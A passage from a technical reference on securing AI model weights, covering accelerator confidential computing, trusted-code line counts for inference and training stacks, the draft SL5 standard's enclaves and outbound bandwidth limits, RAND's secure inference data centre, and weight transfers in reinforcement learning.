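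*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of hardware extensions that add similar protection to an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. Dedicated circuits decrypt code and data as they enter the chip. A separate security chip on the board proves the accelerator's identity and receives the keys. The extensions take up less than 1% of the accelerator's area.

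Graphcore's compiler schedules the work of each of the chip's 1,472 cores in advance. The compiled program therefore fixes every data transfer, and nothing has to be decided on the host at runtime. The owner compiles and encrypts the program on a trusted machine, so the compiler is still part of the trusted computing base (TCB) but doesn't run on the host.

In tests, ITX increased the training time of the largest image-recognition model by 3%, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds. It increased the smallest model's time by 58%, mainly because of one-time set-up, which would be a smaller share of a longer run. The prototype was a development board, and some security steps were unfinished, including having the chip check the program's fingerprint after decrypting it.

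ITX's memory is an even tighter limit than Ascend-CC's. The Graphcore chip has about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so holding the example's weights would take

200 GB ÷ 0.9 GB ≈ 222 chips,

and the prototype supports one. The links between chips are unencrypted. Streaming the weights from the host at 32 GB per second instead would take more than 6 seconds for every pass through the model. Serving many customers would also need a trusted front end to re-encrypt their requests, which would put some code back on a CPU.

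Current NVIDIA systems scale to multiple GPUs but keep the host's software in the TCB. The Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypts the links between its GPUs but still needs a confidential virtual machine that contains NVIDIA's driver. No published system seems to combine an untrusted host with encrypted links between many accelerators.

### Moving the machine-learning library: VECODI

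*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest reductions, from 34,865 lines of code to 1,523. The system runs on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor for devices such as sensors. TrustZone divides this chip into a normal part and a secure part, which holds keys and sensitive code.

The usual way to protect a model is to run the inference code in the secure part. This puts 34,865 lines of code there, most of them a machine-learning library that the inference code needs. VECODI runs the library in a third area, which can't read the secure part and can't be read by the normal part. The secure part then needs only 1,523 lines, to authorize requests and to create, run and erase the third area. This added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that takes 1.16 seconds.

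For weight secrecy, the inference library belongs in this inventory's TCB, because it reads the decrypted weights and Kiri and colleagues rely on the model's owner to make sure it doesn't leak them. That makes the TCB closer to 36,000 lines than to 1,523. VECODI does prevent a flaw in the library from exposing the other secrets on the chip. A similar division would be useful on a server, where it could keep long-term keys away from the inference code.

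The model in the tests takes up 76 KB, so the 200 GB example is about 2.6 million times larger. Roughly half of even that small model stays unencrypted in the chip's permanent storage. The model's owner issues a permit for a limited number of inferences, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers, and this feature carries over easily to larger models.

### Small engines on a large base

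Several open-source projects have rewritten the inference engine. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c (2023) runs Meta's Llama 2 models on a CPU with a single C file of about 700 lines. llama.cpp is far larger because it supports many models, number formats and types of chip.

Compact versions of the big servers appeared in 2025. nano-vLLM has about 1,200 lines of Python, and LMSYS's Mini-SGLang has about 5,000, compared with nearly 300,000 for the full SGLang. Both compact versions can batch requests and split a model across GPUs. In its developers' test, with a small model on a laptop GPU, nano-vLLM was slightly faster than vLLM, so dropping support for hundreds of models needn't make a server slow.

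These engines still rely on all the software beneath them. The table estimates the total amount of code for an AMD GPU, because Mai and colleagues counted the Linux and AMD code that one such GPU needs, and NVIDIA's driver has no published count. The last column describes a hypothetical engine that calls AMD's software directly.

| Layer | vLLM | 1,200-line rewrite | 1,000-line engine without PyTorch |
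|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 620,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| PyTorch | 1,491,000 | 1,491,000 | 0 |
| ROCm | 397,000 | 397,000 | 397,000 |
| Linux kernel, core parts | 845,000 | 845,000 | 845,000 |
| AMD's kernel driver and its supporting code | 659,000 | 659,000 | 659,000 |
| Total | 4,012,000 | 3,393,000 | 1,902,000 |

Replacing vLLM with the compact rewrite removes more than 99% of the engine's code but only 15% of the total. Removing PyTorch as well cuts the total by 53%. One person could read the 1,000-line engine in a day but would need 8.6 years to read everything in the last column. The counts come from different years and tools, so only the large differences are meaningful. They also exclude firmware, mathematical libraries and the GPU compiler, which has about two million lines including its tools.

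The open-source framework tinygrad has its own Python drivers for some AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. They control the GPU without the vendor's kernel module or user-mode library. In 2025 the project kept its core, including these drivers, under 20,000 lines, not counting machine-generated files. If tinygrad replaced PyTorch, ROCm and AMD's kernel driver, the total in the table would fall to about 865,000 lines, nearly all of them in the Linux kernel.

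tinygrad's drivers still load the vendor's signed firmware, which on NVIDIA GPUs includes GSP-RM. They also give an ordinary Python process direct control of a device that can read host memory, so the owner has to restrict the GPU's memory access in hardware. The drivers mainly serve consumer cards, and there seems to be no version for NVIDIA's confidential mode.

### Inference without a GPU

An owner can also remove the GPU, along with its driver and firmware. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters entirely inside Intel's CPU TEEs. One of these, SGX, excludes even the operating-system kernel from the TCB. A 1,000-line engine on Gramine, the 20,000-line runtime mentioned earlier, would total about 21,000 lines, which one person could read in about a month. That count excludes the C library and Intel's own enclave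 code and firmware.

This would be the smallest stack here that could plausibly run the 200 GB example model, but it would be slow. To generate a token, the machine has to read all the weights from memory. A server CPU with eight channels of ordinary memory can read about 300 GB per second:

200 GB ÷ 300 GB per second ≈ 0.67 seconds.

Eight H100s, each reading its own 25 GB of the weights, take about 7.5 milliseconds, so the CPU is roughly 90 times slower. Batching lets several users share each read, but a CPU has much less arithmetic capacity than the GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues found that CPU TEEs can sometimes be more cost-effective than GPU TEEs, so CPU inference could suit a valuable model with few users, though not a popular chatbot.

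The table compares how far each approach has been tested or designed to go.

| System | Largest model tested | Accelerators | Input shapes and batches | Main code still beneath or beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 124 million parameters | 1 | Variable, with checks at each launch | Inference software, its Linux kernel, AMD firmware |
| GPUReplay | Image-recognition models | 1 | Fixed for each recording | OP-TEE or board firmware; full GPU stack on the recording machine |
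| Ascend-CC | 13 billion parameters | 1 | Tested with one request at a time | Chip firmware, including Linux |
| ITX | Image-recognition models | 1 | Fixed by the compiler | Security firmware; compiler on another machine |
| VECODI | 76 KB | None | One input at a time | Machine-learning library |
| nano-vLLM and Mini-SGLang | Not limited by design | Several | Variable | PyTorch, kernel, driver and firmware |
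| CPU TEEs | 70 billion parameters | None | Variable | Inference engine, enclave runtime or guest kernel, CPU firmware |

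## Proposals for high-security facilities: the SL5 standard and RAND's inference data center

The smallest inference stacks run on one chip or use no GPU, so an owner who wants to serve the 200 GB example model at normal speed still has to run a lot of code on the machines that hold the weights. Two proposals from 2026 focus on securing the facility where that code runs. The draft SL5 standard puts training and inference inside a boundary that very little data can leave. RAND's design covers only inference, so the owner can decide in advance exactly what software will run and prove parts of it correct.

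### The SL5 standard's Weight Enclaves

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect its models to be worth more as researchers inside the company than as products for customers. The network they describe therefore has no internet connection and offers no public service.

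This *SL5 Network* can span several offices and data centres. It contains one or more *Weight Enclaves*, which house every system that reads the protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, inference and mechanistic interpretability (research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour) take place in these enclaves. Each enclave is in a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

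An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Before a program enters the enclave, the owner has to test it thoroughly enough to guard against an attack by a state, then sign it. Nobody may use an interactive coding environment inside, so an engineer who wants to change one line of the training loop has to write the change outside the enclave and have it tested and signed before deploying it.

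The SL5 standard calls for "only minimal necessary software" but sets no limit on lines of code. An owner could sign vLLM and PyTorch, which together have about 2.1 million lines, but would then have to show that the testing was good enough to protect against an attacker with $1 billion.

During training, PyTorch, NCCL and the checkpoint writer handle weights, so they have to run inside the enclave. Data loading and experiment tracking don't need the weights, so an owner could run them on other machines in the SL5 Network, which would keep image decoders and dashboards away from the model. PyTorch could no longer generate GPU programs at run time, because the accelerators are allowed to run only signed code.

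### What the accelerator has to do

Even inside an enclave, the standard doesn't trust the host computer with the weights. It gives the job of protecting them to the accelerator, in roughly this order:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and the version of its firmware, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. It receives the weights in encrypted form.
3. It cuts off the host's access to the memory where it will put them, and then decrypts them.
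4. It checks the signature on every program before running it, including the small programs for single operations.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.

Accelerators also have to encrypt the data they send each other and authenticate one another without relying on the host. Thiergart and colleagues name Ascend-CC, the research system on a Huawei chip, as a promising model for this design.

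On a chip that met all these rules, the host's Linux kernel, its GPU driver and the Python process would no longer be in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the secrecy of the weights. The accelerator's firmware would still be in the TCB, and the weights' secrecy would depend almost entirely on it, because anyone who could alter it could switch off the memory isolation and the attestation. The standard requires the chip to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, as NVIDIA's H100 already does.

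Current products fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE on the CPU for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add the missing features, so owners have to ask for them while a chip is still in design. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. It also tells owners to test a sample of the chips they receive, for example by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware.

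### Checked, fused GPU programs

As with Anthropic's loader, signing each program is not enough, because a host that chooses the inputs to an approved matrix multiplication can learn the matrix. Thiergart and colleagues call any sequence of approved operations that extracts data a *composition attack*.

They suggest two defences. The firmware can accept operations only in an approved order, as Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the owner can run only *fused kernels* (GPU programs that each combine many operations), after checking that they cannot leak data alone or together.

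If the example model has 80 layers with ten operations each, a host that launches every operation separately makes 800 launches per forward pass. A compromised host could try to read or replace the intermediate values between any two launches. Fusing each layer into its own program would still leave 79 places where the host could interfere. If one fused program runs the whole pass, the host supplies the tokens and gets back only the next token.

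Fused programs don't require the chip maker's cooperation, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that the programs may make the owner's software more complex. They suit inference best because the forward pass follows the same steps each time, though an engineer would still have to build the exchanges between the eight GPUs into the program. Training is harder because it adds the backward pass and the optimizer, which researchers often change. Interpretability is probably the hardest case, since its researchers want to see the intermediate numbers that fusion hides. The draft leaves open whether either defence is feasible for all these kinds of work.

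### A physical limit on outbound data

The standard's second line of defence is meant for cases where an attacker has got past the software. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how many bits per second can leave, whatever the programs inside do. The limit does not apply to incoming data.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the number to each owner, who should base it on the size of the model and the expected attacker. At an illustrative limit of 100 kilobits per second, the example model would take

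200 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 ÷ 100,000 bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The table compares other limits, again chosen for illustration. The last column assumes 4 bytes of text per token.

| Outbound limit | Time for 200 GB to leave | Text that can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 18.5 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
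| 100 kilobits per second | 185 days | 3,100 tokens per second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 310 tokens per second |

A thief could shorten these times by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This would reduce the model to 50 GB, usually with some loss of quality, and sending it at 100 kilobits per second would take 46 days. If the owner kept the model in four enclaves, a thief who controlled all of them could send a quarter from each and finish in 12 days. An owner should therefore calculate the limit for all enclaves together and for the smallest copy worth stealing. Larger models are easier to protect because they take longer to send. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 TB at 2 bytes each, which would need about 10 years at the same limit.

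All legitimate output must also fit under the limit. An inference node that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out 320 kilobits per second, more than three times the limit in the example. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. They say the defence works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that an owner needs other controls if it isn't.

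The limit also means that the storage servers for checkpoints have to be inside the enclave, even if they receive only ciphertext, because the example's 1.4 TB checkpoint would take about 3.5 years to transfer out. A GPU core dump with 25 GB of weights would take 23 days, which makes it hard for an engineer to move one to an ordinary debugging machine by mistake.

### How much the limit relieves the software

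An attacker who exploits one of vLLM's code-execution flaws to take over a GPU worker could copy out 200 GB of weights in minutes from an ordinary node with a fast connection. Behind the 100-kilobit-per-second limit, the attacker would have to stay in control for six months and compete with legitimate output for the connection. That gives the owner time to find the intruder, so a single undiscovered flaw in 2.1 million lines of code is less likely to lead to the theft of the whole model.

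But the standard assumes an attacker who can spend years on an operation, so six months may not be long enough. Thiergart and colleagues describe the limit as a cap that holds even if nobody notices the theft, but it caps only the rate, and the total stolen keeps growing. The owner therefore needs either a much lower limit or a good chance of detecting the traffic. The standard also calls for monitoring, bandwidth accounting and regular tests that try to get data out.

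The bandwidth limit does little to stop the theft of small secrets. At 100 kilobits per second, a 256-bit decryption key can be sent in less than 3 milliseconds. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key, and such copies may well travel outside an enclave, because the standard has owners carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. A description of a new training method is also small enough to send easily. Nor does the limit prevent someone from altering the model. The software that holds keys therefore needs as much scrutiny as it would without the limit, and so do the hardware and firmware that enforce it.

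### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for models that have finished training. The design divides each facility into strict partitions and uses *data diodes*, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. In a typical diode, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software can send anything back.

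Inference needs traffic in both directions, so a facility of this kind would have to receive requests over one link and send answers over another. An attacker who exploited a flaw through the request link could not get data back over it, but could still send data out over the answer link. A diode restricts the direction of data but not the amount, so an owner might want to add a bandwidth limit to the answer link.

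The software is fixed and has only the features that the facility needs, so reviewers could finish reading one version before the next replaced it, which is barely possible with vLLM. Whenever a new model needed different code or someone found a flaw, the owner would have to get the changed parts reviewed again.

RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design has these restrictions because good software alone would not stop leading states. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo explains that these states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

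RAND judges that owners could build these facilities today with proven technology. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach, and the Task Force still doubts that suitable accelerators will arrive in time. These assessments probably differ in part because RAND's facilities have a narrower task. They run fixed software for a few vetted users, so they can rely more on walls, partitions and one-way links, and less on the accelerator's own protections against its host.

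However, the facility protects only the copy of the weights inside it. The training cluster that produced the model held the same weights in GPU memory and in checkpoints, and a state that had broken into the cluster would have no reason to attack the data centre.

### What formal methods could prove

*Formal methods* use mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, not just the tested ones. The seL4 microkernel is a well-known example of software with such a proof. RAND wants formal methods used on its facility's critical components and on the protocols between partitions.

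A proof covers only the property in the specification, and it assumes that the layers below work as expected. If an inference server were proven never to mix up two customers' data, it could still return weights in its answers. A proof about the loader would have to assume that the GPU's closed firmware does what NVIDIA says it does. Small components with clear rules, such as a key-release service or a protocol between two partitions, are therefore much better candidates for proof than PyTorch.

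*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It says that proofs cannot remove every risk but will probably secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components. It also suggests that AI coding agents could make proofs affordable at scale.

The Keystone project, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), is already trying this on inference servers. It involves Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, with funding from the British research agency ARIA. It aims to build software that serves language models and has machine-checked proofs of correctness, and to use AI for much of the work. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because an AI system can search for a proof and a separate program can then check it.

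Keystone is mainly meant to prevent outages and leaks between customers who share a GPU. Zhao and colleagues found flaws in vLLM and SGLang that show these are real problems. To protect weights, an owner could build on such a server but would need further proofs of which data can reach the output and what happens to the key.

### Cost and the pace of research

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that companies will pay for them without help, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. The essay proposes government funding and suggests starting with small pilot facilities "that support inference but not pretraining". The pilots would be used to train staff, test the technology and, in an emergency, protect models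 that turn out after training to be dangerous or strategically important.

Nevo also writes that a leading AI company's codebase can contain up to billions of lines. The figure links to an article about Google's repository, which holds code for far more than AI. Only a small part of such a codebase can read plaintext weights, and an enclave is meant to keep the rest of the code away from those weights.

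The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow research. Testing and signing every change takes time, and engineers lose the interactive tools they normally use to diagnose problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that combining SL5 with productivity would take unprecedented industry-wide coordination. It also predicts that, on the current path, AI will reach the thresholds for automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

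Thiergart and colleagues respond by applying looser rules outside the enclaves. In the wider SL5 Network, researchers can try out code that has not had full human review. Protected models can also write experiments that run there, in confined environments with few privileges. This should help with small-scale work that doesn't touch the protected weights. It helps much less with the main training run or interpretability research on the protected model, where the strict rules apply to every change.

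Training across several sites would be affected most. Exchanging 200 GB of gradients once between two enclaves over a 100-kilobit-per-second link would take 185 days. The draft describes daily exchanges on physical drives as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. It also includes a request for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough, which might allow a less restrictive rule.

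Nevo's more general reply to the objection is that companies and governments should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, since having the option does not in itself slow anyone down. The Task Force likewise wants a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a good argument for starting on buildings and chips early, since neither can be ready at short notice. But waiting to activate SL5 postpones the burden on research without reducing it, and the burden would begin just when a company's models had become most valuable and its competitors were closest. Activating SL5 also could not undo earlier thefts of weights.

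## Training clusters and inference nodes compared

RAND's data centre and Nevo's proposed pilot facilities both leave out training, partly because inference runs a smaller and more stable set of programs. The published line counts give a rough measure of how much smaller that set is.

The comparison covers three set-ups. The training cluster is the group of 64 H100s that share the example model and run PyTorch. The full inference server is one machine running vLLM on top of PyTorch. The minimal node has one GPU and a hypothetical 1,000-line engine. The engine calls NVIDIA's user-mode driver directly and runs GPU programs that the owner compiled on another machine. The example model would fit on this node if the GPU were a B200 and each parameter took one byte.

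### Lines and suppliers

| | Training cluster | Full inference server | Minimal inference node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, core parts | 845,000 | 845,000 | 845,000 |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 935,000 | 935,000 | 935,000 |
| PyTorch | 1,491,000 | 1,491,000 | 0 |
| Inference engine | 0 | 620,000 | 1,000 |
| Safetensors, main file | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Total lines | 3,272,000 | 3,892,000 | 1,782,000 |
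| Time for one reader | 14.9 years | 17.7 years | 8.1 years |
| Suppliers, at least | 16 | 26 | 5 |

The totals are this reference's own sums of other people's counts. For the training cluster, the sum is

845,000 + 935,000 + 1,491,000 + 900 = 3,271,900.

The full server adds vLLM's 620,000 lines to that. The minimal node drops PyTorch and has 1,000 lines in place of vLLM.

Some of these counts are more reliable than others. The count for PyTorch's compiled code is repeatable, vLLM's is an estimate, and the kernel's dates from 2023. The least reliable is the count for NVIDIA's modules, which comes from a blog post, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*. It puts the source that NVIDIA released in May 2022 at over 935,000 lines, and the driver has probably grown since then. The figure also seems to cover all five modules listed in NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules*, including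 two for displays that a server can leave out.

These totals show less code in a training cluster than in an inference server because the table has a count for vLLM but none for NCCL, the RDMA libraries, the storage system or training add-ons such as DeepSpeed. The table also leaves out the Python interpreter and the small packages that PyTorch requires, but this affects the training cluster and the full server equally.

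Each company or open-source project counts as one supplier. All three set-ups share four suppliers: the Linux kernel project, NVIDIA, the safetensors project and the project that develops the JSON parser safetensors uses. Python, PyTorch, Triton and PyTorch's required packages add ten more in both the training cluster and the full server.

- Training cluster: 4 + 10 + 1 for the RDMA libraries + 1 for a storage system = 16
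- Full server: 4 + 10 + 1 for vLLM + 11 for its outside libraries = 26
- Minimal node: 4 + 1 for whoever writes the engine = 5

PyTorch, vLLM and safetensors all belong to the PyTorch Foundation. Counting the foundation as one supplier lowers the number of suppliers to 24 for the full server and 15 for the training cluster. Counting the makers of the CPU, the start-up firmware and the server's remote-management controller raises all three numbers by up to three. Depending on these choices, the number is 15 to 19 for the training cluster, 24 to 29 for the full server and 5 to 8 for the minimal node.

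### Closed binaries

A line total can't include the closed binaries, so they need a list of their own.

| Closed binary | Training cluster | Full inference server | Minimal inference node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware (GSP images of 61 MB for several generations; FSP and SEC2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN (hundreds of megabytes each) | Yes | Yes | No, if the engine has its own GPU programs |
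| NVIDIA's assembler | Yes | Yes | On the build machine only |
| Firmware for RDMA cards and switches | Yes | If the model spans several machines | No |
| Firmware for NVLink switches | Yes | If the model spans several GPUs | No |
| Storage software such as VAST's | If the owner buys it | Only if it receives plaintext | Only if it receives plaintext |
| CPU microcode and most start-up firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

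The minimal node omits the large mathematical libraries but keeps the GPU firmware and the user-mode driver, which are the parts that outsiders understand least. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential-computing system, which depends on both, as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, is probably the closest published inventory. It compares the software of AI data centres with that of scientific supercomputers in three categories: system software and development kits, deep-learning libraries, and resource management. It was written to find security gaps, so it is more useful for checking which components belong in an inventory than for checking line totals.

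The line counts omit two kinds of firmware, and Guo and Tomlinson cover threats to each under a separate heading. UEFI firmware starts the machine. Baseboard management controller firmware runs on a small computer on the main board that lets administrators control a server remotely. Drean and colleagues list a conventional BIOS at about 1.5 million lines. Adding that many to the minimal node would increase its total by 84%.

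### What the counting rule does to the totals

The choice of what to count changes the result far more than any error in a single count.

| What the total includes | Training cluster | Full inference server | Minimal inference node | Training ÷ minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct handlers only | 1.49 million | 2.11 million | 1,900 | 790 |
| Direct handlers, kernel core and GPU modules | 3.27 million | 3.89 million | 1.78 million | 1.8 |
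| The same, with all of Linux and everything in vLLM's repository | 45.0 million | 46.0 million | 43.5 million | 1.03 |

A small inference engine is either 790 times smaller than a training stack or differs from it in size by 3%, depending on how the two are compared.

The bottom row's count for Linux 7.2, 42.6 million lines, comes from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by sk at OSTechNix. Two of the tools sk ran, tokei and scc, gave that figure, while the raw total was 43.2 million. The two totals are so close that the lower one must still include most of the comments and blank lines. It also includes AMD's GPU driver, which a node with NVIDIA GPUs never loads.

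The middle row gives the fairest comparison for weight secrecy. Leaving out the kernel makes the minimal node look much safer than it is, because a flaw in the running kernel can expose the weights. Including source code for hardware the machine doesn't have would count code that can't expose anything.

The kernel also changes too fast for a one-time audit to be enough. It grows by about 400,000 lines every two months, including comments and documentation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). Reading only the additions would take 11 full-time reviewers, each covering 1,000 lines a day. An owner who compiles only a small part of the kernel would need fewer.

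### Why dropping the training code saves little

Let *S* be the code that training and inference share, *T* the code that only training needs, and *I* the code that only inference needs. Training then exceeds inference by a factor of

(*S* + *T*) ÷ (*S* + *I*).

In the middle row of the table above, *S* is about 3.27 million lines, which covers the kernel, NVIDIA's modules, PyTorch and safetensors. *I* is vLLM's 620,000 lines. There is no reliable line count for *T*, but the formula gives a rough idea of how large it would have to be.

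| Assumed training-only code, *T* | Training ÷ inference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 620,000 lines | 1.0 |
| 2 million lines | 1.35 |
| 4.5 million lines | 2.0 |

Training would need 4.5 million lines of code that inference doesn't use to have twice as much code as inference. A distributed storage system might account for much of that, but its servers are not part of the trusted computing base (TCB) if the cluster encrypts checkpoints before sending them.

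PyTorch's optimizer and autograd count as part of *S* here because they come in the same package. Moving them to *T* would raise the ratio only a little, judging by the 5% difference in library size that Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured.

A large cut has to come from *S*. The designs from earlier sections give these approximate sizes for an inference node:

| Change | Lines that remain |
|---|---|
| vLLM on PyTorch, unchanged | 3.89 million |
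| Replace vLLM and PyTorch with the 1,000-line engine | 1.78 million |
| Also replace NVIDIA's kernel modules, by using tinygrad | 865,000 |
| Run on a CPU in an SGX enclave, with Gramine as the runtime | 21,000 |

Only the enclave excludes the Linux kernel from the software that handles unencrypted weights, and it is roughly 90 times slower than eight H100s. An accelerator that decrypts the weights itself, like the one in Ascend-CC, could also exclude the kernel and keep most of the speed, but no line count for its firmware is available for the table.

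The difference between training and inference matters only when *S* is small. If *T* is 620,000 lines and *I* is negligible, training has 19% more code than inference with today's *S*. It would have about 30 times as much if the two shared only the 21,000-line enclave base.

Training can also benefit from a smaller *S*, as Honeycomb and ITX showed with small models. But the smallest systems, such as GPUReplay, work only because the sequence of GPU jobs is fixed, and training code changes constantly.

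### The case for a very small inference node

An inference node is a good candidate for removing much of the software that handles unencrypted weights, because its weights and operations are fixed. It needs no optimizer or checkpoint writer, and it needs no compiler if an engineer compiles the whole forward pass in advance. It rarely needs a debugger, because the operator can restart it from the same weights.

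The inference node also doesn't need software for data loading or experiment tracking. Both are exposed to the outside, so removing them improves security more than their line counts would indicate. A small inference engine does not have to be slow, as the 1,200-line nano-vLLM suggests.

### Serving across many machines

Large services have reasons to put code back. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe the communication library that the AI search company Perplexity uses in production. One of its jobs is *disaggregated inference*, in which separate machines process the prompts (prefill) and generate the answers (decode). It handles a request like this:

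1. A scheduler picks a prefill machine and a decode machine and forwards the request to the decode machine.
2. The decode machine reserves memory for the KV cache and tells the prefill machine where that memory is.
3. As the prefill machine finishes each layer, its network card writes that layer's part of the cache into the decode machine's GPU memory.
4. The decode machine counts the writes as they arrive and starts generating when it has them all.

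Cancelling a request is harder when prefill and decode run on separate machines. The decode machine can't reuse the memory until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped writing, because a late write could overwrite another user's data. Such coordination code has to be correct on every machine, and a node that works alone doesn't need it.

The library offers remote writes but not remote reads, which Licker and colleagues left out because they are too slow for this purpose. Leaving them out also helps secrecy a little, since a compromised machine can't use the library to fetch weights from another. Many of the network cards the library uses can still do remote reads, so an owner would have to forbid such reads when registering the memory.

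Disaggregation lets an operator add prefill and decode machines separately as demand changes, but it doesn't make a single request faster. With a 235-billion-parameter model, it increased the time to the first token from 214 to 260 milliseconds for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and from 16.7 to 17.1 seconds for one of about 128,000. Licker and colleagues attribute most of the delay to an extra pass in their inference engine.

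An owner can decline that benefit more easily than before, because each machine can now hold a larger model. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up 1 TB, which is too much for the 640 GB on eight H100s but fits in the 1.46 TB of usable memory on eight B200s. For most models the choice is therefore about cost, and a company with millions of users would give up a lot by keeping every machine separate.

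Frequent software updates are a weaker objection. vLLM is released every two weeks, mostly to support models and hardware that other people use. An owner with one model can keep a small inference engine unchanged until the model changes or someone finds a flaw.

### Reinforcement learning sends weights all the time

In reinforcement learning, inference servers generate answers, another program scores them, and trainers use the scores to update the model. The trainers then send a copy of the new weights to the inference servers, and the cycle repeats many times during a run.

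Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found in *WeightBridge* that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of the total time waiting for these weight transfers. Several companies have built systems to shorten the wait.

| System | Weights sent | Sender and receiver | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashNext-RL | About 260 GB | Trainers to 24 GPUs in 6 inference engines | 15–18 seconds |
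| fabric-lib | 1 trillion parameters | 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs | 1.2 seconds |
| WeightBridge | 61 GB | 2 training machines to 2 inference machines | 0.18 seconds |

The slowest of these, in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), follows the usual method. A single training process gathers each layer from the other trainers, converts it to the checkpoint format and sends it through NCCL to all 24 inference GPUs in pieces of at most 1 GiB. The network needs only about 0.7 seconds to deliver the bytes to each machine. Gathering, converting and loading the weights take up most of the remaining time.

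With fabric-lib, every training GPU writes its share of the weights straight into the memory of the inference GPUs that need it. A controller decides once, at the start, which GPU sends which parameter to which other GPU, and in what order. A full update of the Kimi K2 model took 1,233 milliseconds, including 518 for reassembling the sharded weights and 357 for waiting for other GPUs. At most 42 milliseconds of network transfer did not overlap with other work. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of that size.

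WeightBridge handles the case where trainers and inference engines arrange the weights differently, which is normal because each side uses the layout that suits its own GPU programs. It loads a checkpoint full of index numbers into both sides and sees where each number ends up. It then plans the transfers so that no link carries the same data twice. The shortest possible time for an update is

*T*min = max(*M* ÷ *B*T, *M*v ÷ *B*v),

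where *M* is the size of the model, *B*T the trainers' combined outgoing bandwidth, *M*v the weights that one inference machine needs, and *B*v that machine's incoming bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues tested machines with 400 GB per second each. At that speed, eight trainers could send the 200 GB example in 0.06 seconds and one inference machine could receive it in 0.5 seconds, so an update would take at least half a second.

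#### What this does to the inference node

A node that takes part in such a run can't be the minimal node, because it needs an RDMA card, its driver and firmware, and a transfer library that handles plaintext weights directly. WeightBridge also relies on Mooncake, another project's library, for the RDMA transfers. An AI coding agent connected WeightBridge to an existing training framework in 24.5 minutes, excluding experiments, but a person would need much longer to review the added code.

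Some designs make extra plaintext copies of the weights. In *RLBoost* (2025), a separate transfer process on every training machine manages a buffer in host memory that holds the full weights. WeightBridge can also stage weights in host memory so that the GPUs keep working during a transfer. But in Jiang and colleagues' test on a fast network, the quickest set-up was the one without staging, which makes the fewest plaintext copies. GPUs stalled for 138 milliseconds per update without staging, compared with 609 milliseconds with staging on both sides.

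Checking the weights also becomes harder. A root hash in the start-up parameters can't cover weights that change after every step, so the trainers would have to sign each version. With fabric-lib, the inference nodes "remain unaware of the transfer", because the network card writes to their memory without involving their software. The nodes would need an added step that checks the new weights before using them. In WeightBridge, this check could go in an optional function that runs just before an engine installs an update.

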